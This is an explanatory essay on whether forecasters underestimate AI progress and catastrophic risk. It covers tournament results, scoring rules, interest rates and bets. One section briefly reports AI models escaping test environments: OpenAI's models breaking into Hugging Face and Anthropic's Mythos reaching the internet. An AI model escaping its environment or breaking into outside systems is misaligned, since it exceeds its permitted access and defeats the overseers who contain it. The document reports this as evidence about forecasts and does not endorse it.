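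A mistake could also have made the estimate too high, but a forecast of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk from error drops to about one in a billion.

The same allowance for error would hardly change the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI, because it is already thousands of times larger than one in a million. But a forecast based on judgment is more likely to be flawed than a physics calculation, and the risk if it is flawed may be much higher. The skeptic's estimate rose from 0.12% to 2.1% in this way when she gave her opponents a one-in-ten chance of being right.

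The formula challenges the smallest forecasts most, such as the one-in-a-million chance that some XPT participants gave to an AI catastrophe by 2030. If a forecaster accepts a 1% chance that her reasoning is wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, her forecast must be at least 1 in 10,000.

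## In which direction past forecasts have missed

Whether a 1% allowance for faulty reasoning is enough depends on how often forecasters have been wrong, and in which direction. If a group's forecasts miss badly but are too high as often as too low, its record gives no reason to raise its forecasts of catastrophe.

### The XPT's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Four of the most informative were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked what probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

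| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in subjects from law to medicine) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

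Much the same improvements in language models produced all four results, so this is closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. If the results were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. If the least likely result guaranteed the other three, the evidence would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

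The same participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. They captured about 0.01 million, so the forecasts were about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

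In all six cases the experts expected more change than the superforecasters. They therefore did better on AI and worse on climate technology, and the two groups scored almost the same overall. Moving every forecast further from present conditions in 2022, to correct for status quo bias, would have improved the AI forecasts and made the others worse.

General optimism or pessimism about technology doesn't explain both errors either. A more likely reason is that a company can improve a program and release it the same month, while a hydrogen plant needs permits, cheap electricity and customers. If so, AI systems may gain abilities sooner than forecasters expect, but some of the ways AI could kill people also depend on factories and laboratories, which change slowly.

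Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On questions about unlikely events, always predicting no change is hard to beat even when the probabilities it gives are too low. Suppose ten independent disasters each have a 3% chance of happening. There is a 74% chance that none of them happens, in which case someone who gave each a 0% chance gets a better score than someone who correctly gave each 3%.

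The median forecast did better than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. The XPT's figures for catastrophe are also medians, so this is mildly reassuring about them. But taking the median did not help with AI, because nearly everyone made the same error.

The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so the results give no reason to think that better short-range forecasters were more worried or less worried than the others.

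A real connection could still be hidden by luck. Suppose the true correlation between skill and forecasts of extinction is 0.4, but only a tenth of the variation in scores on these 38 questions comes from skill. The correlation that researchers would expect to see is

0.4 × √0.1 ≈ 0.13

which is too small to tell apart from zero with a hundred or so people. More questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance while experts gave it 9%.

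### Other forecasts of AI progress

The XPT's errors about AI are part of a longer series. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt started a contest in which forecasters predicted AI scores on several benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the actual scores on benchmarks such as MATH were higher than almost any they had thought likely. The crowd on Metaculus was among the best calibrated.

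Sources disagree about who did worst. By that account, it was the superforecasters working for the company Hypermind, who still underestimated progress in the second year, when the machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Steinhardt for the view that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The two works may be referring to different years of the contest.

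Following the trend more closely would have improved forecasts for some benchmarks but not all. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Many people expected several more years of slow progress, but OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% at the end of 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked them how well AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

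A reader of those results thought the jump was less impressive than it looked. When the institute asked the question, the best four models had each solved one of the 15 problems, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the total by two. An expert who said 14% was predicting about two correct answers, so her forecast was three problems too low, a much smaller underestimate than "five years early" suggests.

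METR measures how long a software task AI can complete 80% of the time, counted in the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Those forecasts would be about right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of 2026.

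By then, superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. Their median date for AI to manage eight-hour tasks was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. Their average forecast of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale, also rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, compared with 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts. Repeated upward revisions suggest that earlier forecasts were too low, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make it now. But two surveys give only one revision, and 11% of the panelists lowered their forecasts by more than a point.

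*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, discusses an early 2026 survey about when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

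The AI systems are level with the superforecasters but not ahead of them, so the 2028 forecast has not yet failed. The human scores also date from 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment adds that many AI systems enter, so one may eventually come out ahead by luck. The institute plans to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026, which should help settle how the two compare.

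### A forecast of the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Metaculus had asked forecasters about almost exactly this in May 2025. Its question, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), was about when an AI would first get into systems outside its designated environment. The median answer was July 2028 in July 2025 and had slipped to November 2028 by November 2025, when forecasters gave a 25% chance of this happening before 8 April 2027.

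The event therefore came more than two years before their median and about nine months before the date by which they gave it a one-in-four chance of happening. It may have come earlier still, since Anthropic had already reported that Mythos got out of a test environment and reached the internet. This evidence is modest because only 16 people answered, and a strict reading of the question might exclude some of these incidents.

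Few forecasters doubted that such an attack would happen eventually, but they expected it to come later. On Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, the question *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* stood at 88% in favour of an incident before 2033. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, said after the attack that earlier measurements of the models' abilities had led it to expect that something like this was possible.

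Forecasters have also predicted AI incidents too early. In May 2023, shortly after the release of Auto-GPT, which let a language model work towards a goal by itself, Metaculus (2023) asked when people would first report significant real-world harm from the use of such a system. The median forecast was 5 May 2024, and forecasters gave a 75% chance that it would happen by mid-January 2025. The question was still unresolved in June 2025.

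The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its own crowd about a more serious event, a state relying substantially on AI to carry out a disruptive cyberattack on another country's critical infrastructure. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and no such attack came before the deadline. If the forecast was right, there was a 96% chance of seeing no attack, but that chance would still have been 90% if the true risk was 10%.

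Questions about when an event will happen create a further problem. If the median forecast is too late, the error is clear as soon as the event happens, but if it is too early, the error isn't clear until the median date has passed. Suppose a hundred such events each had a perfectly calibrated 25% chance of happening by April 2027. About 25 would have happened by then, all well before their median dates, so a list of misses compiled that month would contain about 25 apparent underestimates and no overestimates. The XPT's questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY avoid this problem because they were about how high the scores would be, not when AI would reach a certain level. That makes them better evidence than the question about break-ins. The olympiad question was about the year of the first gold medal, so it has the same weakness as the break-ins question.

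### From faster AI to more catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI must also have underestimated the chance that it kills everyone. But a forecast of AI catastrophe multiplies two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe if there is very capable AI)

The benchmark results only help us judge forecasts of how capable AI will become, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gave very capable AI half the probability she should have, but thought it three times as likely to end in catastrophe as it really is. Her overall forecast of catastrophe would be 1.5 times what it should be, even though she had badly underestimated the chance of very capable AI.

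Critics who infer that forecasters underestimate catastrophic risk because they have underestimated AI progress must also assume that faster progress makes catastrophe substantially more likely. Most forecasters accept that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 in which panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity. They gave one estimate for a world in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

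| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's figures, and they show how much a mistake about progress could matter. Treat the two worlds as the only possibilities. An expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put catastrophe by 2100 at

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

If she then raises her estimate of the chance of rapid progress fivefold, to 50%, her forecast of catastrophe only a little more than doubles, to 6%. Even if she were certain of rapid progress, her forecast would be only 10%. The XPT's superforecasters had less room to raise theirs, since their forecast of extinction went from 0.38% to just 1% when the organisers told them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070.

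Panelists on both sides said fast progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen along the way. Some thought smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause such a disaster by 2050, meaning an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

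The closest link between an AI benchmark and a danger is in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of performance, such as matching teams of expert virologists at solving problems in laboratory work. Most of the specialists did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already did when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it in 2025.

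By their own reasoning, these specialists should have given a figure closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. This is the best argument that underestimating AI led to underestimating the risk of a disaster. However, the 1.5% is also a guess, and nobody has seen whether epidemics become five times as common when AI gets good at virology tests. Someone would also have to use the AI's answers to make a virus in a laboratory. The specialists thought that safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA would together reverse most of the increase in risk.

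Better AI can also make people safer. Epoch AI's analysis of the Hugging Face attack suggests that the most capable models have mostly been good for cybersecurity so far, because their developers restricted access and defenders used them to find and fix many software flaws. Epoch expected this to change if such models became widely available or if AI systems attacked on their own more often.

### Disasters that caught forecasters out

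Several well-known cases suggest that disasters were more common than forecasters expected. If that were true of disasters in general, the critics' premise would matter less.

According to Scott Alexander's essay *A Failure, But Not of Prediction*, superforecasters on 20 February 2020 gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed Covid cases a month later. It had about 234,000. On the day of the forecast the world total was around 76,000, nearly all in China, where growth was slowing. The superforecasters may well have extended that trend, which would have made 200,000 cases look very unlikely. The trend was sensible for China, but there were already about 1,000 cases elsewhere, and those only had to double every four days or so for the total to pass 200,000, which they did.

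Zucker lists several reassurances by officials and newspapers from the same weeks. The World Health Organization said that preliminary investigations had found no evidence that the virus passed between humans, and Anthony Fauci, a leading US health official, said that it wasn't a major threat to Americans. None of these statements included a probability, so nobody can work out how wrong they were. Zucker repeats Alexander's point that waiting for proof was itself a mistake. If an asteroid had a 10% chance of hitting the Earth, governments would prepare for it rather than tell people to stay calm until the impact was certain.

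Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British officials warned publicly that an attack was coming. French military intelligence doubted it, largely because Russia would lose so much by trying to conquer the country. That was a good reason to think an invasion would be foolish, but Putin ordered it anyway. The Americans then erred in the opposite direction, warning that Kyiv might fall within days, which it didn't. Someone who expected things to stay as they were would have been wrong about the invasion but right about Kyiv.

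Economists have a far longer record of missing recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), by Zidong An, João Jalles and Prakash Loungani, covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Of the 153 recessions in those countries, the average private-sector forecast had predicted only five by April of the year before.

Good forecasters would also have missed most of these recessions. The 153 recessions occurred over 1,449 country-years (63 countries over 23 years), or roughly one year in ten. An economist who knew only this would give each country a 10% chance of recession next year. Her single best guess of the growth rate would be positive every time, so she would "miss" all 153. A record of best guesses therefore can't show that anyone gave recessions too low a probability.

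They also found that economists kept underestimating the depth of a recession until the year was almost over, which is harder to excuse because plenty of bad news was available by then. The economists seem to have been slow to react to it, but they were slow to react to good news too, and also missed strong booms. Their forecasts stayed too close to normal growth in both directions. This is status quo bias, and it makes forecasts too gloomy about as easily as it makes them too cheerful.

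Climate scientists may understate danger more consistently. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists had underestimated several effects of warming, including sea level rise. They blamed the profession's respect for restraint, which makes scientists look unprofessional if they overstate a danger but careful if they understate it. Not all climate projections have been too low. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970 and found that 14 were consistent with what happened, after allowing for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

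Sea level is perhaps the better comparison for AI, because scientists understood how carbon dioxide warms the air much better than they understood how ice sheets break up. The UN's climate panel could not model the faster flow of ice into the sea, so its 2007 report left most of that effect out of its projected range. Leaving out effects that nobody can calculate pushes a forecast down, but the XPT's participants didn't have to do this, since anyone could add a guess for dangers they couldn't describe.

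### Upheavals that never came

Forecasting researchers have often worried about the opposite error, expecting too much change. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked specialists whether some condition, such as a country's borders or its form of government, would stay the same or change in one direction or another, and they gave too much probability to change. That is partly why the Good Judgment Project's training warned volunteers against this error a few years later.

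The same specialists also declared some events impossible that then happened. The two findings are compatible because it is easy to expect the wrong changes. Suppose a political scientist in 1988 thought that Quebec would soon leave Canada and that the Soviet Union would last for decades. She would have predicted a change that didn't happen and missed one that did. Her forecasts as a whole might show that she predicted too many upheavals, but knowing that wouldn't have helped her foresee the Soviet collapse.

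The record of disease forecasting includes apparent false alarms as well as Covid. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have as many as 1.4 million cases of Ebola by the following January if nobody did anything more to stop the disease. The whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. But the estimate helped to persuade governments to send doctors and build clinics, so the low total doesn't show that it was a bad one. Counting it as a failed prediction of doom is the same mistake as treating Snow's conditional warning about nuclear bombs that way.

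Investors' crash forecasts are cleaner evidence. William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Robert Shiller analysed decades of surveys in *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys* (2016). The surveys asked Americans how likely the stock market was to crash within six months as catastrophically as it had in October 1929 or October 1987. The typical answer was around 10%, and the average was nearly twice that. The historical frequency is about 1%, because there have been only two such crashes in about a century, or 200 half-years.

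The investors' estimates were too high by a factor of ten or more, partly, it seems, because vivid events influenced them. They gave higher probabilities after a recent earthquake near their homes, although earthquakes nearby have no bearing on share prices. Some may have been thinking of slower collapses, like the one in 2008, which would make their answers less unreasonable. Answering in percentages may also have inflated their estimates, as it may have inflated the public's estimates of extinction risk.

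Gamblers make a similar error with money at stake. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers examined millions of starts in American horse races for *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (2010). People who bet on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of their money, while those who always backed the favourite lost about 5.5%. A winning $1 bet at 100 to 1 pays back $101, so to return only 39 cents on the dollar such horses must win about once in

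101 / 0.39 ≈ 259 races

If the odds were accurate, a horse at 100 to 1 would win about once in 101 races. The racetrack's cut accounts for part of the difference between that rate and how often such horses actually win, but the track takes a cut of bets on favourites too. Some gamblers may know the horse is a bad bet and enjoy the chance of a big win. Snowberg and Wolfers found that misjudged probabilities explain the betting patterns better than a taste for risk does.

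In the crash surveys, at the racetrack and in the XPT, people were asked to put a figure on a specific unlikely event, unlike in the recession forecasts. An economist forecasting next year's growth may never consider a banking crisis, but an investor who has just read the words "October 1929" can hardly avoid thinking about a crash. By this comparison, the XPT's forecasts of human extinction are more likely to be too high than the expectations of people who never raise the subject.

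But the comparison works much better for people like the investors than for superforecasters. The investors' answers were ten times the historical frequency, whereas superforecasters have practised looking up such frequencies and starting from them. Their known error about AI was to expect too little of it, and several of them put the chance of extinction from AI at zero, although even very unlikely events should get a probability above zero.

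## Whether scores and markets reward a forecast of catastrophe

A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that has a 1% chance of happening loses very little on average, at least under the Brier score. Critics can therefore argue that forecasts of catastrophe are low partly because forecasters have little incentive to get them right.

### What it costs to say 0.1%

Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. On the simple Brier scale, the mistake worsens the score she should expect by

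(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

She would lose just as much by saying 50.9% about a coin toss.

Under the logarithmic score, the same mistake costs her

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

The units are *nats*, the usual name when the logarithm is natural. The two penalties are on different scales, so it is more useful to compare each with the penalties for other mistakes under the same scoring rule.

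| True chance | Forecast | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Correcting a 40% forecast to 50% improves the Brier score 123 times as much as correcting the tenfold understatement, but it improves the logarithmic score only about one and a half times as much. A forecaster who wants a better Brier score should therefore work on a close election rather than the disaster. The Brier score depends on how close a forecast is in percentage points, while the logarithmic score is much more sensitive to ratios and gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens.

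Both rules penalize a forecast that is ten times too high more than one that is ten times too low, but this gives a forecaster no reason to lower her forecast. If she thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the true chance, she gets the best expected score under either rule by forecasting their average, 5.05%.

But a contest that awards a prize only for first place can reward forecasters for understating small risks, even though honest forecasts score better on average. When the questions cover a handful of unlikely disasters, usually none of them happens, so a forecaster who always predicts no change, or who lowers every small probability, will usually outscore an honest one.

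None of this lowered the XPT's extinction forecasts directly, because the organisers didn't pay anyone according to whether humanity survives. But it does mean that a forecaster who wants to look sensible can raise or lower a small probability, depending on whom she wants to impress, with almost no effect on her score.

Extinction, unlike smaller disasters, would also leave no one to score the forecasts. Anyone who grades them in 2101 will find that humanity survived, so a forecast of zero will get the best score under every scoring rule, whatever the risk was.

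### Thiel's investors

Peter Thiel described the investor's version of this problem in "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" (Hoover Institution, 2008). The news was full of nuclear proliferation, engineered viruses and runaway warming, but share prices had kept climbing. Thiel thought investors had little to gain from worrying, because someone who bets on the end of the world misses years of profit if it doesn't come and has nothing left to buy with her winnings if it does.

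Pessimists also lose influence on market prices as they lose money. Thiel noted that people who predict financial doom have been wrong for so long that they have little capital left to invest. Suppose an investor spends 2% of her wealth each year on insurance against a collapse. After 30 quiet years, she has 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of what she would have had without the insurance. She then has about half as much influence on prices, even if the insurance was fairly priced.

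Thiel's main example is a company whose shares will be worth $100 each if globalisation succeeds, which for him means that civilisation holds together. He puts the chance of that at one in ten and calls the alternative "too terrible to consider". In theory a share should cost $10, but it will be worth $100 in every world where investors survive. He asks whether it would make sense to pay more than $10, perhaps as much as $100.

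How much an investor should pay for a share that will be worth $100 if civilisation survives depends on what else she would do with the money. Suppose the share costs $50 and the chance of ruin is 90%. If she leaves the $50 in a bank, she will have about $50 if civilisation survives and nothing useful if it doesn't. If she buys the share, she will have $100 or nothing useful. The share is the better choice at any price below $100, and the chance of ruin makes no difference, because ruin wipes out the bank account too. But if she would otherwise spend the money on a good dinner tonight, she shouldn't pay more than about $10 for a one-in-ten chance of $100. The risk therefore affects her choice between saving and spending, but not the price of one investment relative to another.

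Insurance against global catastrophe is the reverse case. Thiel observed that Warren Buffett had moved heavily into insurance and reinsurance (insuring other insurers). In a quiet year, an insurer keeps the whole premium. After a disaster on the scale of the September 2001 attacks, it pays claims but can then charge more, and insurers' shares rose after those attacks. After a surprise nuclear bomb, the government would probably rescue the insurer or cancel some of its policies. If the disaster is bad enough, nobody is left to make a claim. The insurer therefore has little reason to charge enough for the worst cases.

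Thiel went further and suggested that very high share prices might be a sign of danger. He thought people invested so much in internet companies in 1999 because they could no longer believe in a future anywhere else. This is hard to test because hope would produce the same prices, and he admitted that nobody can measure the chance of success when history happens only once.

His argument works best for disasters that end markets. Investors who had bet against American mortgages collected large sums in 2007 and 2008 because banks and governments could still pay them. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would probably leave some markets open too, so investors have more reason to think about catastrophe in the XPT's sense than about extinction.

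### Spending now and saving less

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise if people expected humanity to die out soon. People would see less point in saving, so borrowers would have to pay more to attract the savings that remained. In the blog post that preceded the paper, they suggested "You can short the apocalypse" as a slogan for the argument, and aimed it at Thiel.

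They start from a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. σ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time, and ρ measures how heavily they discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, so rapid growth also raises rates. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

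To see what extinction risk does, take a lender who would normally accept 2%. If there is a 1% chance each year that nobody will be around to repay or be repaid, she needs a rate r such that

0.99 × (1 + r) = 1.02

which gives r ≈ 3.03%. A yearly risk of 1% therefore adds about one percentage point to the interest rate.

The same method shows how much the forecasts from 2022 and 2023 would add if investors believed them and assumed the risk was spread evenly over the years.

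| Forecast of disaster from AI | Yearly chance | Added to the real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (XPT superforecasters) | 0.005% | 0.005 points |
| 3% by 2100 (XPT AI experts) | 0.04% | 0.04 points |
| 20% by 2100 (concerned group, 2023) | 0.3% | 0.3 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | About 7 points |

Long-term interest rates often move by more than 0.04 percentage points in a day, so we can't use the bond market to judge whether the XPT's experts or its superforecasters were right. It can only be evidence against forecasts that disaster will come soon.

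The evidence against them looked fairly strong. The US government's 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his co-authors built a simple model in which AI either kills everyone or raises growth to 30% a year. The model gave a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of such AI, 5.9% with a 45% chance of it by 2043, and about 9.3% with a 50% chance by 2032. The 2.8% was already higher than the actual rate, but the predicted increases were far larger than that error.

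A high rate would also be hard to interpret. In the model, raising the chance that advanced AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because investors who expected to become very rich would push rates up almost as much as investors who expected to die.

There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills in middle age, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies of the Cold War found that people saved less when they thought nuclear war was more likely, though Chow and colleagues think these studies have severe limitations.

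### Why rates might not show it

Fear of a disaster that people expect to survive has the opposite effect on interest rates. Someone who thinks she may lose her job in a war but survive will save more, which lowers rates. So even if investors are very worried about both extinction and lesser catastrophes, the effects on interest rates could partly cancel out.

People who expect extinction may also keep saving money. If they think they can't prevent it, they may plan only for the futures in which they survive, just as a card player who is losing badly plays as if she will draw the one card that could let her win.

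Someone who thinks the market is wrong also can't easily profit from correcting it. She could bet that interest rates will rise, as Paul Christiano has said he did by betting against 30-year government bonds. If rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and a bet against it would make a large profit. But if AI kills everyone without warning, rates never rise and she never collects. Chow and colleagues accept this and recommend borrowing instead. Someone who expects a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5 on average, whether or not market prices ever reflect the danger. That is correct, but few people can borrow large sums for decades at close to the rate governments pay.

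Other objections concern growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" isn't one thing. If AI leads to medicines that nobody can buy today, for example, people who expect them have a reason to save. In a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the return on the safest investments falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains go to people who own shares, while the people who buy bonds mostly live on wages and fear losing them.

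Interest rates could also rise without anyone expecting to die. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that the people who are richest when advanced AI arrives will control most of its labour. In his model, expecting this is enough to raise rates substantially before the AI exists.

### What bond markets have done since 2022

The 30-year real rate had risen to roughly 2.5% by the end of 2024. If fear of extinction were the only cause, the increase would imply an extra extinction risk of nearly 1% a year. Central banks and heavy government borrowing are much more likely causes. The Mercatus Center's interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, still covered, among other topics, why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth weren't showing up in interest rates.

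News about AI seems, if anything, to push interest rates down. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI closer, with no clear change around the other 13.

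In the simplest economic model, a fall like this means that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an event that would make money worthless, such as human extinction or an age of unlimited plenty. If the second explained the whole fall, each release would have reduced the yearly chance investors gave such an event by about 0.1 percentage points, and all 30 together by nearly three. That is very hard to believe, because investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of almost 3%, when the whole 30-year real rate was below 2%, and then lower it whenever AI turned out better than expected.

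Andrews and Farboodi tested this by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same day. Both are worthless if humanity is extinct by then so, as with Thiel's share and the bank account, the chance of extinction doesn't affect the ratio of their prices. If investors had changed their minds only about extinction or unlimited plenty, the ratio would have stayed the same. It moved at longer maturities, so something else must have changed too, though the statistical evidence for the movement is modest.

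Several explanations would fit, such as AI enriching people who save a lot or faster growth making the government's debts look safer. Andrews and Farboodi don't think their data can show which is right. Their results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but provide very little evidence about how likely investors think it is to kill them.

### Paying the pessimist first

People who disagree about whether the world will end can get around Thiel's problem by having the optimist pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are living on the Earth's surface.

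If Yudkowsky valued a dollar equally in either year, the bet would be worth taking only if he thought there was at least a 50% chance of the world ending in time. But it is also a 13-year loan. Doubling the money over 13 years takes a real interest rate of

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5%

That isn't bad for an unsecured loan, so someone who wanted the money early might accept it even if they thought doom quite unlikely. Caplan gets a decent return if the world survives and Yudkowsky pays. Both could be happy with the terms even if they agreed about the risk, so the terms are very weak evidence of what either of them believes.

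The pessimist also benefits from the money only if she spends it before the catastrophe, so the optimist has to trust her to find twice as much later if it doesn't happen. This matters little for $100 but a lot for a sum big enough to show real conviction.

Small probabilities are harder still to bet on. If both sides ignored interest, a fair repayment on $100 would be about $101 for a 1% chance of doom and $100.10 for a 0.1% chance. Even a slight doubt about whether the borrower will pay would outweigh that 91-cent difference. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan says nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn did, so there are only a few private arrangements and no market price for doom.

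### Grading forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal scoring* avoids the wait by grading forecasters on how well they predict what another skilled group will say. Suppose the other group's median forecast of extinction by 2100 is 2%. A forecaster who guessed 2% gets a perfect score, one who guessed 10% gets a poor score, and the organisers can pay them both that week. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, recommends the method because ordinary tournaments give feedback on existential risk far too slowly. It also proposes similar tests for other judgments that nobody can score directly, such as which explanations are insightful and which precautions would help most.

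The hope is that the groups will converge on the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer becomes a *Schelling point*, one that people choose without consulting each other because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two strangers who have to guess the same number for the height of Mont Blanc will do best by trying to remember the actual height.

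Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned forecasters either to predict other forecasters' answers or to predict the outcomes and be paid under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is good evidence that people try as hard under this method as under ordinary scoring. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for questions about extinction, because forecasters who answer checkable questions have had years of feedback on similar ones and know that the other forecasters have too.

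Without that feedback, forecasters can converge on almost any estimate. If a forecaster believes the risk is 0.3% but expects everyone else to repeat a famous estimate of 5%, she scores higher by saying 5%. If they all reason this way, they all get perfect scores, as they would if they all said 0.01%. A specialist who notices a danger the others missed gains nothing by reporting it. The method therefore can't correct a bias that everyone shares, whether toward the status quo or toward alarm.

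The XPT participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk, which is some support for low forecasts. Someone who knows what other people think has probably listened to their arguments, and may have better judgment in general.

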